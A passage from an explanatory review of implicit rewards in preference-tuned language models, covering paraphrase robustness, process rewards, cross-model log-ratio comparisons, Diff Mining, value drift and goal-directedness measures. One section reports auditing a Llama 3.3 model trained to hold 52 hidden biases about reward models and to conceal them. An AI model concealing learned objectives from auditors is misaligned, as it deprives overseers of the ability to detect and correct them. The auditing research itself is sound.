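| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 0 | 14 |
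| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 5 | 13 |

Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the 400 paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid. A second model flagged only 9 of the 400 as doubtful.

The explicit models won every comparison on both the paraphrases and the original test set, by almost the same margin on each. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit rewards' scores by 6.7, so these figures alone do not show that implicit rewards are more sensitive to paraphrase. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set also tests wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This is a reasonable interpretation of the gap on the original test set, but not a separate measurement.

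Razin and colleagues got clearer evidence from a second run, in which they trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths problems with correct and incorrect solutions. On held-out RewardMATH pairs, explicit and implicit rewards were both about 97% accurate. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit rewards were 98.8% accurate and the implicit rewards 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The paper classes the switch to RewardBench as a change of wording, but solutions from two collections probably differ in other ways too.

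After maths training, both kinds of reward were close to guessing on chat, with 43% to 49% accuracy, so doing "comparably" on a new subject can mean that both do badly. On code, the implicit rewards again did better, with 74.0% accuracy against 60.4%.

It is unclear why implicit rewards did better on code, or whether they generally would. In Lin and colleagues' tests with Gemma 2B, the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback got 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench (maths and code), and the implicit reward got 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found the opposite after training on the same dataset. The amount of data may matter, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Razin and colleagues on 2,000. It might also explain why the two rewards were nearly level on familiar data in one study and ten points apart in the other. More training pairs cover more ways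 of expressing the same thing, which should help a reward that depends on particular words. Neither study varied the amount of data to test this.

Razin and colleagues ruled out two other explanations in further runs with Llama 3.1 8B. An implicit reward depends on the hidden representations at every token, whereas an explicit one uses only the last token's. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log probability. The pattern stayed much the same when they trained an explicit model on all the representations, or dropped the reference model from the implicit score. The implicit reward's weakness here therefore has little to do with the choice of reference model.

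### Is writing a good answer harder than recognising one?

Another explanation for the gap is that implicit rewards are harder to learn. An explicit model only has to tell good responses from bad ones, while the network behind an implicit reward also generates text, and raising the reward of a response makes the network more likely to write it. If writing a correct proof is harder than checking one, learning an implicit reward for proofs should be harder than learning an explicit one.

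*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, supports this view. According to the paper, producing high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad, and a network needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. The paper also attributes the problem to DPO's use of the probabilities of individual tokens, most of which are rare, which is close to Razin and colleagues' explanation.

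Razin and colleagues prove that, for any reference model, some policy has an implicit reward that scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. One such policy is the optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct responses and zero for the rest. Under that policy, a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as probable as under the reference model. With δ and β both equal to 1, if the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the policy does so fewer than three times in a billion. Its log ratios still rank every correct response above every incorrect one, but it is useless for producing answers.

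The theorem shows that a perfect verifier of this kind exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, Razin and colleagues used graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one in large graphs. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 graphs with ten points each, pairing a correct route with an incorrect one.

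On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit one 0.980. With one attempt per graph, the network behind the implicit reward wrote no correct routes, even for the training graphs. So in this task the network learned to judge routes without learning to write them. The graphs were small and the task artificial, but the harder-job explanation should have applied most clearly in this kind of case.

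The UltraFeedback experiment is also evidence against the claim about capacity. Both kinds of reward got more than 99.3% of their training pairs right, so the implicit rewards had enough capacity to fit the data. Their errors appeared on new pairs. This does not refute the workshop paper, since a network can fit the data and still learn inefficiently.

The workshop paper proposes fixing this by computing the score from the network's raw outputs, without converting them into probabilities. In the four-word example, if training again changes only the last layer, "Sure" would no longer lose reward when "Yes" gains it. "Sure" and "Never" would still have the same reward, though, because neither row of weights would change. The new score would also no longer be a ratio of two probabilities, so the derivation that makes the log ratio a reward would not apply to it.

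Razin and colleagues leave open the possibility that models tuned with DPO perform worse than models tuned with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning because writing responses is harder than judging them. That would be a difference between the policies, and it could exist even if the two rewards ranked held-out pairs equally well.

### Scores for single steps

Developers also use implicit rewards to score the individual steps of a solution. Explicit process reward models often require someone to label every step, but an implicit one needs only a label for whether the final answer is correct. Training adds up the log ratios of all the tokens, multiplies the sum by β, and fits the logistic function of the result to that label. Developers then use the same sum, taken only up to a given step, to estimate how well the solution is going.

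Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that this use does not match the training, because the label constrains only the total score. Suppose a correct three-step solution has a total score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of being correct. The steps could contribute 1, 1 and 1, or −2, 0 and 5, and the training loss would be the same. But after the first step, the estimated chance of success would be 73% with the first split and 12% with the second. In the museum example, the rewards of all possible responses determined every token term. Real training data contain only a few solutions per problem, so many ways of dividing the total fit equally well.

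Their alternative also uses only final answers, but applies the label to every partial solution. The score of a partial solution is β times its average log ratio per token, and training raises this score at every point in a correct solution and lowers it at every point in an incorrect one. A correct solution can contain bad steps, so the label shows how one continuation turned out, not whether each step was right.

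Gao and colleagues tested the scores on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating mistakes in mathematical reasoning. The table gives average F1 scores, which balance missed errors against false alarms and have a maximum of 100. The last column gives the results of an explicit reward model for comparison.

| Starting model | Implicit, tuned with DPO | Implicit, label on total | Implicit, label on every partial solution | Explicit |
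|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The improvement over DPO is 11.3 points for the smallest Qwen model but only 3.2 for the largest. Gao and colleagues also used each reward to pick the best of several complete answers in the format used for training. With Qwen3 8B, accuracy was 46.7% or 46.8% for all three implicit rewards. The mismatch therefore affects how the score is divided among steps more than how whole answers are ranked.

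The mismatch is probably only one cause of the poor scores. The training solutions had labelled sections for assessing, advancing and verifying, which the ProcessBench solutions lack. An implicit reward that relied on this format would do badly on ProcessBench for the same reason it does badly on paraphrases. Gao and colleagues consider both problems real, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

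Scores for single tokens remain hard to interpret even with the improved method. Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens and let the model finish the solution from each. Across 2,500 continuations, the change in score from that one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the answer was correct. Some of this weakness is inevitable, since one token rarely decides a long solution and each continuation ran only once. But the result is still a reason to compare versions on whole responses instead of token by token.

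### Two versions with the same aims

If an implicit reward depends on wording, two versions with the same aims could have different implicit rewards only because their training data used different words. None of these experiments compared versions, so this is an inference from how single models behave.

The four-word example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose version 1 learns from a pair that prefers "Yes" to "No", and version 2 from a pair that prefers "Sure" to "Never". Both developers want the model to agree. After one small step from the same starting model, the implicit rewards are proportional to these numbers:

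| Response | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sure | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| No | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Never | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Average of "Yes" and "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of "No" and "Never" | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The two versions' rewards are identical after averaging over words with the same meaning, even though their correlation after centring is exactly zero when the four responses are weighted equally. The zero correlation therefore does not mean that the versions have nothing in common.

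A comparison of versions should therefore include several paraphrases of each response. The correlation between the versions' rewards can then be computed over individual texts and over the averages for each group of paraphrases. If the correlation is much higher for the averages, much of the difference between the versions lies in wording. The effect should usually be smaller in real models than in this example, because training changes all their layers, so what they learn about one word carries over more to others.

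Averaging over paraphrases can also hide a real difference, since a developer may want a plainer or more formal style. It therefore makes sense to report results both with and without averaging. The paraphrases need checking too, since a careless one can change an answer's quality as well as its wording. If a third model writes them, both versions may assign them very low probability, and log ratios are least reliable for such text. Having each version paraphrase the other's responses would reduce this problem.

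## What have comparisons of real models found?

Log ratios between real models show fairly reliably which words and topics two models treat differently, but they show much less about what training rewarded. Researchers have used them to compare unrelated models, a base model with its fine-tuned copy, and agents before and after reinforcement learning. None of these studies compares successive releases of one product.

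### Unrelated models: Gemma and Llama

Christian and colleagues compared the three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, for a total of 21 pairs. Google developed Gemma and Meta developed Llama, so the two models in each pair have no common ancestor. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the comparison covered each of the roughly 85,500 tokens in both vocabularies as the first token of an answer.

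Raw log ratios failed here because of rare tokens. A model gives every token some probability, including tens of thousands it would never write in reply to this question. The table shows three tokens with made-up probabilities. The last column is explained below.

| Token | Probability under Gemma ($p$) | Probability under Llama ($q$) | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
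| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray code fragment | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-20}$ | −18.42 | $-9 \times 10^{-12}$ |

By raw log ratio, the code fragment is by far the biggest difference between the models, although neither would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

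$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The mixture-weighted log ratio gives a token a large score only if at least one of the models is reasonably likely to write it.

To test the score, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with one of ten words like "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tried eight scores to see which ranked those words as the top ten on held-out prompts. With the prompt format from training, four of the eight recovered all ten words, including the mixture-weighted log ratio. With a different format, the mixture-weighted log ratio tied for best with a version weighted by the tuned model's probability alone. They preferred the mixture weighting because swapping the two models only flips the score's sign. The test was easy because, after 50 passes over the data, the tuned model gave one of the ten words on every held-out prompt.

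The weighted score is no longer a reward. In the running example, B and C have the same reward and the same log ratio, −0.405, but their weighted scores are −0.101 and −0.068 because B was more common before tuning. The weighting also makes large changes in rare behaviour look small. If tuning raises the probability of a dangerous response from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log ratio is 6.9 but its weighted score is only 0.003.

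### "Freedom" and "Love"

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, with positive scores meaning that Llama favours the token. "Love" was among the two lowest tokens every time. The gap mostly grew with the size of either model. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B against each size of Gemma 2:

| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.504 | −0.386 |
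| 9 billion | 0.830 | −0.620 |
| 27 billion | 1.294 | −0.644 |

The Llama model is the same in every row, so the trend must come from Gemma. A token's score always falls as its probability under Gemma rises, which means the larger Gemma models gave "Love" more probability and "Freedom" less. They may have a stronger leaning, or they may put more probability on whichever answer is most likely.

"Freedom" and "Love" fit a wider pattern. Psychologists distinguish agency (individual goals such as success and ability) from communion (relationships with others). Using validated psychological word lists, Christian and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, these differences reversed.

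Both models showed the same pattern before any instruction or preference tuning. A log ratio between unrelated models therefore mixes differences in pretraining with differences in tuning, and it cannot show what each developer rewarded.

First tokens also can't always be read as answers. With Gemma 2 2B, the asterisks that open bold text had the lowest score (−0.506). Gemma presumably often writes its answer in bold, and the word inside the bold text then doesn't count towards any score. On Llama's side, the highest-scoring tokens behind "Freedom" included "That", "Un" and "Friend". The last probably begins "Friendship", a communion word. As in the museum example, the log ratio of a first token depends partly on what the model can still write after it.

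The paper's β is the inverse of β in the DPO convention, so the reward is the log ratio divided by the paper's β. The printed formula instead multiplies the log ratio by β, which is correct only in the DPO convention. If the paper's β is 10 and the log ratio is 2, the reward is 0.2, but the printed formula gives 20. This error doesn't affect the scores above, because the mixture-weighted log ratio doesn't include β.

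### Do preference data remove the base model's leanings?

Developers usually build an explicit reward model from a language model, so the reward model could inherit the language model's leanings. Christian and colleagues first looked at ten published reward models, each built from either Gemma 2 or Llama 3. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included 5 communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, they included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

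Those reward models also differ in training data and method, so the researchers trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. The two models ranked agency and communion words most differently at the start of training. Their rankings moved closer over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, then stopped converging, and a gap remained.

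They repeated the training with about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, and with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second, non-overlapping dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference. More data reduced the gap between the Llama and Gemma bases, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome most of it.

That figure may be specific to this pair of models. Reward models that started from Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones, and still differed from both other families after 100,000 training pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

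This matters for versions of a single product, although the experiment did not include any. A developer who moves to a new base model and trains a new reward model on the old preference data may get a different reward. The implicit rewards of the two versions could then differ even if labellers' preferences have not changed.

### A base model and its fine-tuned copy

Rare tokens are useful when the two models are closely related. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, of a base model and a fine-tuned copy of it to find out what the fine-tuning was about. At any one position, the difference between the two models' logits for a token equals the token's log ratio plus a number that is the same for every token, so ranking tokens by logit difference gives the same order as ranking them by log ratio.

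The method, with the settings they recommend, works like this:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web documents and run both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

The documents can be unrelated to the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a lot about cakes gives "cake" a slightly higher score almost everywhere, even where the word would make no sense. The word's probability there stays tiny, so the mixture-weighted score would not pick up the increase. Counting over thousands of positions reveals it, because a token that rises by chance at one position is unlikely to keep rising at others. Some irrelevant tokens still get through, and in one model strings of zeros were among the top five tokens.

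One model acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences generated by another model with that preference. "Cats" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 11.7% of positions, more often than any other token, and "kitten" and "furry" also ranked near the top.

### Diluted training data

Kocher and colleagues compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier technique that averages the differences between the two models' internal activations and translates the result into tokens. Its developers had argued that models fine-tuned on a single narrow topic are unrealistically easy to detect, and that their method got worse when unrelated text was mixed into the training data.

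The comparison used Qwen 3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, which had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. Dilution ranged from none to two parts of general pretraining text for each part of baking text. GPT-5 mini judged how many of the tokens each method found were relevant. A GPT-5 agent with the tokens and access to both models also guessed the fine-tuning topic and was scored from 1 to 5. Diff Mining did better on both measures at every level of dilution. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited, and this part used only one small model and one topic.

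Dilution also raised pornographic vocabulary in many cases. One suggested explanation is that the general text contained such language. Another is that earlier training had suppressed it and the new training brought it back. Either way, a token can rise a long way without the developer intending it.

A model that had learned false facts about both cakes and Python comments showed a similar pattern. Sorting the boosted tokens into groups that tend to rise together produced one group about baking, one about code and one almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

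### Finding 52 hidden biases

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. A single run of Diff Mining on web text found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. The token "AI" ranked first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

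The highest-ranked tokens depended on the text used. With multilingual text, the top token was "color", which matches a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish responses. With maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

These tokens identify a subject but not what the model learned about it. The belief behind "Kotlin" is that reward models penalise one particular feature of the language, which nobody could infer from the word alone. It is also much easier to recognise "calcium" as a clue with the list of 52 beliefs, one of which concerns atomic numbers. An auditor without the list would see "calcium" next to "for", "in" and "to", which appeared about equally often. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an initial pass before further investigation, which seems about right.

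In all of these cases, the log ratio mainly reflected the content of the training data, so interpreting the result as a reward for mentioning Kotlin would be a mistake.

### Amplifying the difference

Logit diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, uses the same differences to generate text. Before each token, it adds a multiple of the difference between the two models' logits to the tuned model's logits, then samples as usual. This makes rare behaviours from the tuning more frequent, so testers are more likely to see them.

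Suppose a harmful reply is a single token, with a probability of one in a million under the earlier model and one in 10,000 under the tuned one. A tester who draws 1,000 samples from the tuned model has about a 10% chance of seeing the reply at all. Adding the difference in log-probabilities to the tuned model once multiplies the reply's probability by about 100 again, to roughly 1%, so the tester would expect to see it about ten times.

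Logit diff amplification is the token-by-token blend from an earlier section with $k$ above 1, and it also makes the text incoherent at high strengths. Kocher and colleagues point out that if a token starts with a very low probability, the text may become incoherent before the token ever appears in a sample. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text. They also cite a section on logit diff amplification in Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least one developer has apparently tried the method on a commercial model.

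### Stances through the stages of training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. They compared stages of training using the models' answers instead of log ratios. At regular points in training, they asked each model 50 questions on each of 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and they averaged these estimates.

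This measure has an advantage over log ratios because it counts answers with the same stance together, however the model words them. But it can only detect what shows up in 250 answers per topic. The log ratio for a given change in a stance's probability also depends on the starting probability. A rise of 0.38 gives a log ratio of 1.57 from 0.10, but 0.57 from 0.50.

Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts reflected the training data, in which 72% of the WildChat examples on these topics were neutral, many of them refusals, and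 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, changed less. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for some of the cells, but 0.27 is a large change for a stage of training that supposedly leaves stances unchanged. They argue that the effects are small because the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style, so the comparisons contain little information about stances.

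To test this, another model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer was always preferred in one condition and always rejected in the other. Each cell in the table below shows the change in the stance that the data favoured, for Llama 3 3B after WildChat training.

| Topic and favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
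| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Preference tuning can change a model's stances when the data contrast them, at least with DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO reinforces a stance the model already takes and moves it only part of the way towards one it rarely takes. The abortion results don't fit this very well. If opposition rose by 0.90, it must have started at 0.10 or below and become the dominant stance.

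The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. The researchers used the settings that earlier work recommended for each method, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. This may explain some of DPO's larger effect. PPO sometimes changed stances too, by as much as 0.54 in models that started from Alpaca training. But the tables for two different models report identical changes in stance, so at least one table is probably wrong.

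People usually compute implicit rewards as log ratios against the supervised model, which already has the stances it learned in supervised fine-tuning. Two versions trained on the same preference data but different supervised data could therefore have similar implicit rewards, each computed against its own supervised model, and still answer questions about immigration quite differently.

### Does a smaller β keep DPO closer to the reference model?

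Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the policy closer to the reference model and a larger β allows bigger changes. The usual DPO loss, which appears in their paper, implies the opposite. The loss depends on $\beta g$, where $g$ is the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and when labels are unanimous, as theirs are, it keeps falling as the gap widens. For the loss to fall to 0.01, $\beta g$ has to reach about 4.6. That takes a gap of 4.6 if β is 1 and 46 if β is 0.1, so the policy has to move ten times as far with the smaller β.

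The paper describes β in PPO in the usual way, with a larger value keeping the policy closer to the reference model. The β in DPO comes from the same penalty, and Liu, Liu and Cohan's DPO experiments also showed bigger changes at smaller β.

Bhatia and colleagues report that varying β for one model on three topics confirmed their claim. If the effect is real, it probably reflects how fast the model trained, not where it would have ended up. The push on the gap starts at a strength of β/2, so a small β makes the first updates weak, and a short run might stop before the weaker penalty makes a difference. However, common optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates, which should remove most of this effect. It is safer to assume that a smaller β lets a DPO policy move further.

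### Agents before and after reinforcement learning

For agents, one can add up log ratios over a whole sequence of actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, did this for Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared each base model with a copy they had put through one stage of GRPO training on whole tasks, such as navigating a grid, writing programs or working in a command line. The reward came from checking the result, not from preferences.

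They first compared the models on single steps, drawing 16 next actions from each 4-billion-parameter model at the same point in a task. They scored the actions by exact calculation for the grid and by unit tests for the programs. The trained model's actions scored higher on average in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in programming. When the researchers introduced an error just before the step, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%.

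The trained model was clearly better over whole tasks as long as it had enough turns. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Task | Turns allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | All 70 | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Grid | A quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| Programming | All 10 | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Programming | A quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% |

Zhu and colleagues then computed log ratios on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For each turn, they took the log probability of the model's complete response under the trained model and subtracted its log probability under the base model, then added up the differences over the run. The computer's replies cancel because their probability is the same whichever model is acting. The sum reached about 228 for successful runs by the trained model and about 26 for successful runs by the base model.

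A sum of 228 means that the run was about $10^{99}$ times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. Yet the trained model's individual actions were not unusual under the base model, with an average negative log probability of 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the base model could plausibly take each step but would hardly ever take them all in one run, which might explain how the trained model succeeds more often without choosing better at each step.

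The sum of 228 includes the model's written reasoning, while the figures of 12.20 and 10.25 cover only its actions. Log ratios grow with the length of the text, so small changes in how the model words its reasoning could account for much of the sum. A rise of 0.02 per token over 11,400 tokens would add up to 228.

The sums also can't be a good estimate of the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the run succeeds, and the computer responds predictably. The best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the probability of every successful run at a given task by the same factor. If the base model succeeds one time in a hundred, this factor is at most 100 because the total probability cannot exceed one, so the log ratio is at most 4.6. A log ratio of 228 would require a base model that succeeds about once in $10^{99}$ attempts, and GRPO could not have learned much from 16 attempts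 at each such task.

The successful runs of the two models also earned the same reward, but their log ratios differ by about 200. Some of the difference could come from the mix of tasks or the length of the runs. Most of it is probably a preference for the trained model's own way of working, which earned no extra reward.

### Successive releases of one product line

None of these studies compares the log ratios of successive releases, though that comparison would be the most directly relevant to versions. Christian and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically analysed the implicit reward that two existing language models define.

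The data come close to allowing a comparison across versions, because the seven Llama models include several minor releases, each with a log ratio to the same Gemma models. Subtracting one Llama release's log ratio from another's cancels Gemma and leaves the log ratio between the two releases. This works only with raw log ratios, because the mixture weights differ from pair to pair. Comparing the two Llama models directly would also be simpler.

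Diff Mining would also suit this purpose, as long as both releases use the same tokeniser. Kocher and colleagues observe that developers often release a new model as a refinement of the previous one, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples. Only the developer, or an auditor it gives access to, could run the comparison on closed models like these.

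## Is the implicit reward the model's objective?

The implicit reward describes how tuning changed a model's behaviour, and under good conditions it comes close to the reward behind the training data. This makes it an objective in a weak sense, but doesn't show that the network contains such a reward or uses it to choose what to write.

### The case for

A model, its reference model and β determine the implicit reward of every response. This reward predicts labellers' choices on new pairs, with about 77% accuracy in Lin and colleagues' tests on pairs like those in training. If the assumptions of the DPO derivation hold, it equals the reward that training maximised, up to a prompt-dependent shift.

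Inferring aims from behaviour is also a respectable method. Economists infer people's preferences from their purchases. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a formal measure. On Dennett's view, a reward that predicts what a model will write may be as much the model's objective as anything could be.

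### Every policy has an implicit reward

The obvious objection to treating the implicit reward as the model's objective is that every model trivially has one. As explained earlier, every policy is exactly optimal when its own log ratio is the reward, even the policy of a model damaged by random noise in its weights.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about a bottle cap. A reward of 1 for whatever the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else makes the bottle cap optimal in every situation, but this description is not useful.

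The log ratio has the same defect when we use it to explain the model's own behaviour. We have to run the model on a new prompt to get the log ratio of a response to it, so the explanation will always fit. The log ratio can fail to predict the labellers' choices, however, and the damaged model's log ratios would probably do no better than chance. The 77% is therefore informative, but mainly about how closely the implicit reward resembles the labellers' reward.

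The best reply is that some rewards are far simpler than the policy they explain. If the rule "one point for each cited source" predicts most of what tuning changed, including on prompts not used to find the rule, then we have learned something about the model, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

### Measuring how well a reward explains behaviour

The measure by MacDermott and colleagues makes this reply more precise. It asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given reward $U$ than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice between $n$ options, the score is

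$$\max_k\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi_k(y \mid x) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big], \qquad \pi_k(y \mid x) \propto e^{k\,U(x,y)}.$$

$k$ measures how reliably the system pursues the reward. At $k = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $k$ grows it makes fewer mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues use the $k$ that best predicts the behaviour, so even a system that makes many mistakes can get a positive score.

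Their example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best $k$ is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8 for a move towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

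Doubling the reward halves the best $k$ and leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $k$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Random choice is a poor baseline for a tuned model because any fluent text would beat it. A natural adaptation replaces $1/n$ with the reference model's probability and lets $\pi_k$ be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kU}$. The score then can't exceed the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model. Using the log ratio as $U$ reaches this maximum at $k = 1$ for every policy, which isn't guaranteed for other candidate rewards.

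Suppose each of four prompts has two possible answers, one of which cites a source. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and $U$ is 1 for the answer that cites a source and 0 for the other. We fit $k$ on prompts 1 and 2, then use the same $k$ to predict the model's behaviour on prompts 3 and 4.

| Version | Probability of citing a source on prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 | KL divergence per prompt | Score on prompts 1 and 2 | Score on prompts 3 and 4 |
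|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to cite sources | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Random change that looks like a pattern at first | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.193 | −0.639 |
| Random change | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions have moved equally far from the reference model, but the simple reward explains only one of them on the new prompts. Its predictions for the version in the middle row are worse than the reference model's.

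MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure can also become trivial. If we allow any reward over a model's own actions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its text output would not be very insightful. It is better to define the reward on an outcome, such as whether the user's program runs.

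A reward fitted to behaviour can also be narrower than the true one. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal region, which they enlarged from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for a reward fitted to the behaviour stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the true reward did.

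Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, because we can always describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. Likewise, if every source in the test prompts is a newspaper, we can't tell from the score whether the reward is for citing sources or for citing newspapers.

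They conclude that measuring goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but someone comparing versions can still state a candidate reward in advance and report how well it fits each one, without claiming that it is the only correct description.

### Values that tuning left alone

The log ratio measures how the model differs from its reference, so it leaves out anything the two share. Suppose models P and Q both refuse a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. P already did so before preference tuning, but Q started at 1%. P's log ratios for refusing and complying are both zero, while Q's are 4.6 and −6.9. With β = 1, refusing has no advantage over complying under P's implicit reward and an advantage of 11.5 under Q's, although the two models behave identically.

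One response is to choose an earlier reference, such as the pretrained model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that label their own training data, uses Mistral-7B as the reference, although preference tuning started from a copy that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The log ratio then covers both stages, so it also includes the effect of imitating example responses, which involved no reward. Preferences already in the pretrained model, like the one for "Love" or "Freedom" in Gemma and Llama, still don't show up in the ratio.

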